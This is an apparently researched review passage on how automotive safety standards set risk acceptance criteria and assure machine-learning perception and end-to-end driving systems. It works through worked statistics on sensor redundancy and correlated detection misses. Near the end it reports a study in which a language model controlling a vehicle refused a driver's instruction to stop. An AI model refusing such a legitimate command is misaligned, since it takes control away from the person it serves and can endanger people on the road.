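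ISO 26262 does not define how safe is safe enough for automated driving. It requires engineers to fix every error they find, but no perception system detects every pedestrian at the specified distance in all conditions. Its quantitative methods cover random hardware failures, but not a camera that works as designed and occasionally misses a pedestrian.

Werling and colleagues use redundancy and statistics instead. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their errors are independent, the estimated probability that the whole system fails is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

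That calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. If spray from a lorry blinds two of them at once in one encounter out of 1,000 on average, the system fails at least that often, which is about 90 times the calculated rate. A test with 1,000 encounters would have a 37% chance of including no such case.

BMW's method was good enough for regulators to approve a level 3 system, which most published proposals have not achieved. However, the approved system has a narrow ODD, and the published examples use simplified numbers, so nobody outside the company can use them to check how safe the real system is.

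### What an average hides

Koopman and Widen object to judging safety mainly by whether a vehicle beats human drivers on average. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Hardly anyone would accept this outcome, even though the overall balance of risk is positive.

The same thing can happen less visibly in a risk norm. In this continuation of the invented example, a software update makes the car safer overall and twice as dangerous to pedestrians:

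| Frequency per hour | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian collisions | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Severe injuries from these | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Severe injuries from all other incidents | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| All severe injuries | 10 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. Koopman and Widen cite figures from Pennsylvania, where the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A robotaxi that drives only on good roads in fair weather should easily have a lower death rate than the state average. New cars also have features such as automatic emergency braking that many older cars lack, so a company could credit its ADS with a benefit that comes from those features.

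A developer can meet the objection by applying several criteria at once. Koopman and Widen themselves treat a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They would also require that the vehicle does not shift risk onto vulnerable groups or drive negligently, that it conforms to industry standards and regulations, and that the developer deals with ethical concerns. The draft definition of a risk acceptance criterion does not rule out using several. In the example, a separate limit for injuries to pedestrians would have stopped the update.

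Adding limits requires more evidence, though. If the limit for severe injuries to pedestrians were 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, confirming it only by test driving would take 7.5 × 10⁸ hours, two and a half times as long as for the overall limit.

Werling and colleagues compare BMW's system with human drivers separately on injuries of any severity, on severe or fatal injuries, and on deaths, and the system has to do better on each with a safety margin. But they leave out crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Koopman and Widen want companies to count all crashes as well as those where the ADS is at fault. They describe a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that brakes so unexpectedly that other cars hit it from behind twice as often as they hit cars driven by people, with the other driver legally to blame each time. Whether the robotaxis could have prevented those crashes is debatable,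 so the company should at least publish both figures.

### What regulators mean by "safe"

A company's own criterion also has to satisfy the law. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) examined the rules of the UN, the EU, Germany and the UK and found that none explicitly defines both safety and risk. The UN regulation for level 3 and the EU regulation for fully automated vehicles do define unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also refers to careful and competent human drivers.

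This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car could therefore have a positive risk balance compared with actual traffic and still fall short of the British standard.

Nolte and colleagues found the German rules contradictory. One rule requires that operating an automated vehicle not endanger life and limb at all, which no vehicle can guarantee. Another allows no significant increase over the usual risk of local traffic, and a third requires tests to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven vehicles. A developer could satisfy the second rule and fail the other two.

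The German rules also confuse ISO 26262 with ISO 21448. At junctions, the car must stay at least three seconds away from a possible collision. A manufacturer that deviates from this must provide a systematic safety evaluation, which counts as state of the art if it follows ISO 26262. But a car can pull out too close to oncoming traffic without any malfunction, and Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 covers that case.

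## How does it treat components built with machine learning?

Artificial intelligence has its own annex in ISO/TS 5083, Annex B, which has about 17 pages and, like the other annexes, is only informative.

The requirements in clauses 6 to 9 apply to a car that uses neural networks, because the networks are part of the ADS. If a company sets a limit on injuries, for example, the injuries a badly trained network causes count towards it. But a customer can't learn from a claim of conformity how the company trained and tested its networks. A customer who wants to know can add Annex B or ISO/PAS 8800, the separate AI specification, to the contract.

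### From neural networks to AI in general

In ISO/TR 4804, Annex B covered only deep neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming by hand. The 2019 industry white paper had a similar appendix. In *Safety First for Automated Driving*, the companies divided the development of a network into four steps:

1. define
2. specify
3. develop and evaluate
4. deploy and monitor

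Each step was supposed to produce evidence for the safety case. For a pedestrian detector, this evidence could include a description of the task, requirements for the training images, test results, and reports from cars in service. The companies recommended treating machine learning as one software component in a modular system. Their safety measures applied to networks that learn from labelled examples before launch and do not keep learning on the road.

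By March 2023, the draft annex covered AI in general. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", but ISO dropped "cybersecurity" from the title before publication.

Public descriptions of the finished annex are very short. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes the annex, then still a draft, as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) write that ISO/TS 5083 treats AI algorithms as software components that need safety evidence and validation. This is close to the 2019 recommendation. Neither source describes the annex's methods, so ISO/PAS 8800 is the better guide to what a developer would have to do.

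### ISO/PAS 8800, step by step

ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024 and covers AI in any safety-related function of a vehicle. Its definition of an AI model requires that human knowledge does not completely define the model, so it includes neural networks but excludes fixed sets of hand-written rules. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) find this definition more useful than the broader ones in other standards.

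ISO/TS 5083 gives principles for building an "assurance argument" for each project, meaning an argument that the AI parts of the vehicle are safe. It doesn't set detailed requirements, which ISO considers impossible because the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast.

BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example in January 2025. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies most of the steps to a camera-based traffic sign detector.

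The developer starts with the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis allocates to the AI system. Hawkins's requirement is a limit on the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. He uses this limit, the camera's frame rate, the car's braking distance and the way its software combines detections to derive a requirement for single images. The detector must find the stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and rarely report signs that aren't there.

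Engineers then need a measure they can use in training. Hawkins chooses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false alarms and the accuracy of the box the detector draws around each sign. The detector must score at least 0.90 in various amounts of rain, fog and glare, and with damaged or partly hidden signs. Because the score is combined, fewer false alarms can offset more missed signs. Hawkins therefore asks the developer to justify why a score of 0.90 satisfies all the original requirements, though he doesn't work through the calculation.

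ISO/PAS 8800 gives datasets their own life cycle, from requirements and collection to maintenance. The developer must analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement and must be able to trace the data requirements back to the safety requirements. Hawkins's detector is for British roads, but its roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. In his example, engineers remove signs that don't apply in Britain and some of the speed limit signs, which are too common. They have too few images of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones, some made with generative AI, and check a random sample. Hawkins doesn't explain where they would get images of British signs that Germany lacks.

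For verification, people who did not develop the detector assemble a separate dataset with additional hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen detector keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins wants verification to show that the detector copes with fog as well as a competent driver does. That comparison requires testing drivers as well as measuring the detector's haze score. If the detector isn't good enough, the developer can improve it or ask the vehicle-level team to keep the car out of thick fog.

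Hawkins adds to the assurance argument after each stage, so it develops along with the detector. His example goes through the process only once and ends before the car is on the road. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the remaining duties during operation. The developer must monitor the AI system, have a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and get any modified version re-approved before releasing it.

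### How the documents divide the work

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, which ISO leaves to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or under specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, but *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ordinary software around it does not. For example, a program that resizes camera images before the model receives them stays under ISO 26262.

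The AI system gets its requirements from the vehicle level, and its developers have to report its known limits to the vehicle-level team. If a detector works in light fog but not in heavier fog, for example, that team can then restrict the ODD, add a different type of sensor or build in redundancy.

Nolte and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for requiring traceability between the two levels without giving a method for it. They suggest starting with the car's behaviour. In their hypothetical example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The dangerous behaviour is driving too fast to stop, and it arises because nobody specified that the car must allow for people it can't see. If the car uses machine learning to perceive its surroundings, this leads to a requirement that the training images contain labelled hidden areas. The method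 connects the two levels qualitatively, but it doesn't turn a limit on injuries into an error rate for the network.

A developer might also fail to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a component if they look only at its rating under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, describe a level 2 system that mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway next to it and offers hands-off driving there. In their hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), they conclude that this error requires only ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible. When they analyse the same error under ISO 21448, they find that it could cause a severe collision and needs further assessment.

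### Ten images of one pedestrian

Hawkins starts with misses per 1,000 miles and ends with a percentage of images. A pedestrian detector shows why this conversion is difficult.

Suppose the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per encounter, as in the previous section's invented example, and the car hits the pedestrian only if the detector misses them in ten images in a row. Tests on single images show that the detector misses pedestrians 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰, far below the limit. If they are fully correlated, meaning the detector recognises a given pedestrian either every time or never, the probability is 10%, which is 500 times the limit. Tests on single images give the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

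Much less correlation can still push the failure rate over the limit. Suppose the detector always misses one pedestrian in 1,000, perhaps because of unusual clothing, and its other misses are independent. Its overall miss rate can still be 10%, but it now fails in about one encounter in 1,000, which is five times the limit.

Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) support the concern. When an automated car followed another vehicle, raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

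Cars usually track objects from one image to the next, so an isolated miss does little harm. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Its developer would need the probability of 14 misses in a row. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in single images. The formula can differ between conditions, so someone still has to find out how errors cluster in fog or at night.

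A developer can also set requirements for sequences directly. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, allows the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It also requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. A detector that missed 7% of the time, independently in each image, would fail this second requirement because about 4% of its sequences would contain two or more misses. Five images cover only half a second, so longer gaps in detection need a separate test.

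Hawkins's 95% figure has the same weakness. A detector could meet it by missing each stop sign in one image out of 20, which is probably harmless, or by missing one stop sign out of 20 in every image.

Testing whole encounters avoids the problem but takes more work. The developer needs 15,000 encounters to confirm the limit, and each encounter counts as one test even if it provides ten images, which would make 150,000 images in total.

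### Catching up with general AI standards

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, found that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in covering AI's dependence on data and the whole AI life cycle. By then, general standards existed for data quality and the AI life cycle.

The survey came out in November 2024, a month before ISO/PAS 8800. ISO/PAS 8800 has since filled much of the gap, with about 15 pages on datasets and a clause on operation that includes retraining and re-approval.

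Retraining remains a problem because, as Ullrich and colleagues point out, it changes the network's internal weights and makes earlier proofs of its safety obsolete. They would rather retrain the network offline at intervals, with checks each time similar to Germany's periodic vehicle inspections, than let each car learn on the road. A fleet updated monthly would then need new safety evidence every month.

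### When one network does all the driving

Everything so far assumes that the car has a separate detector to test. In an "end-to-end" system, a single neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. It may never draw a box around a pedestrian, so an engineer has no detection score to measure and no obvious place to set a limit on missed pedestrians.

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the British developer Wayve, built a framework from existing standards and applied it to Wayve's end-to-end system. They take the stages after launch, which are monitoring, incidents, changes, and updates, from ISO/TS 5083. For datasets, they combine the safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800 with a separate scoring method. A full safety case would have at least 150 parts.

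The parts Chen and colleagues present cover requirements and data, test staff, and procedures for monitoring and updates. For instance, the company provides the test staff's CVs and checks their qualifications to show that they are suitable. Such records are useful, but they could look much the same for a car that drives badly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on standards alone is difficult for such new technology.

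The behaviour-based analysis by Nolte and colleagues is a better argument for adapting the standards. Testers can check whether a car slows down beside parked vans without knowing how its software works. The data requirement would have to change, because a network that learns by imitating drivers may not use data in which hidden areas are labelled. It might instead need recordings of people driving cautiously past parked vans.

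*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) argues the opposite. It says the best-performing end-to-end models are the least suited to listing and testing cases one by one, as existing standards assume, and that no amount of data covers every form a disturbance can take. It proposes a mathematical bound that also holds for conditions nobody has driven in. So far, the evidence comes from a simulator with two roads, one camera and a network that controls only the steering. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), finds that public evidence for end-to-end systems consists mostly of benchmark results, and that formal verification is much less developed.

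The objection applies most strongly to component-level arguments. With a single network, a developer can't use BMW's shortcut of testing sensors separately and combining the results. Risk criteria, hazard analysis and monitoring still make sense for the whole vehicle, but the developer has to show much more by testing the complete car.

Developers can reduce that burden by putting a simpler system beside the network. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 already allows them to divide a safety requirement between redundant and diverse elements. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), a guard compares each command with explicit traffic-safety rules and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative, and task success rose by 15%.

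This guard needs information about the scene from the driving model, so if the model misses a pedestrian, the guard may not detect that braking is necessary. Skoglund and colleagues write that in such designs, the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can step in for every kind of failure. A guard can therefore reduce what the safety argument for the network has to cover, but may not remove the need for one.

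Large language models raise a further problem, because carmakers usually buy them from AI companies. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested four of them with 30 standard requests in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns spoken requests into vehicle commands. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers took less than a tenth of a second, but others took many seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres each second. The tests show that such failures occur, but they don't measure how often they would occur in traffic.

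Feakins and colleagues conclude that the solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are incomplete for this use. Faster models could solve the delay. But a carmaker has little control over how an AI company trains its model, and without access to the training data, the carmaker can't carry out the dataset analysis in ISO/PAS 8800.
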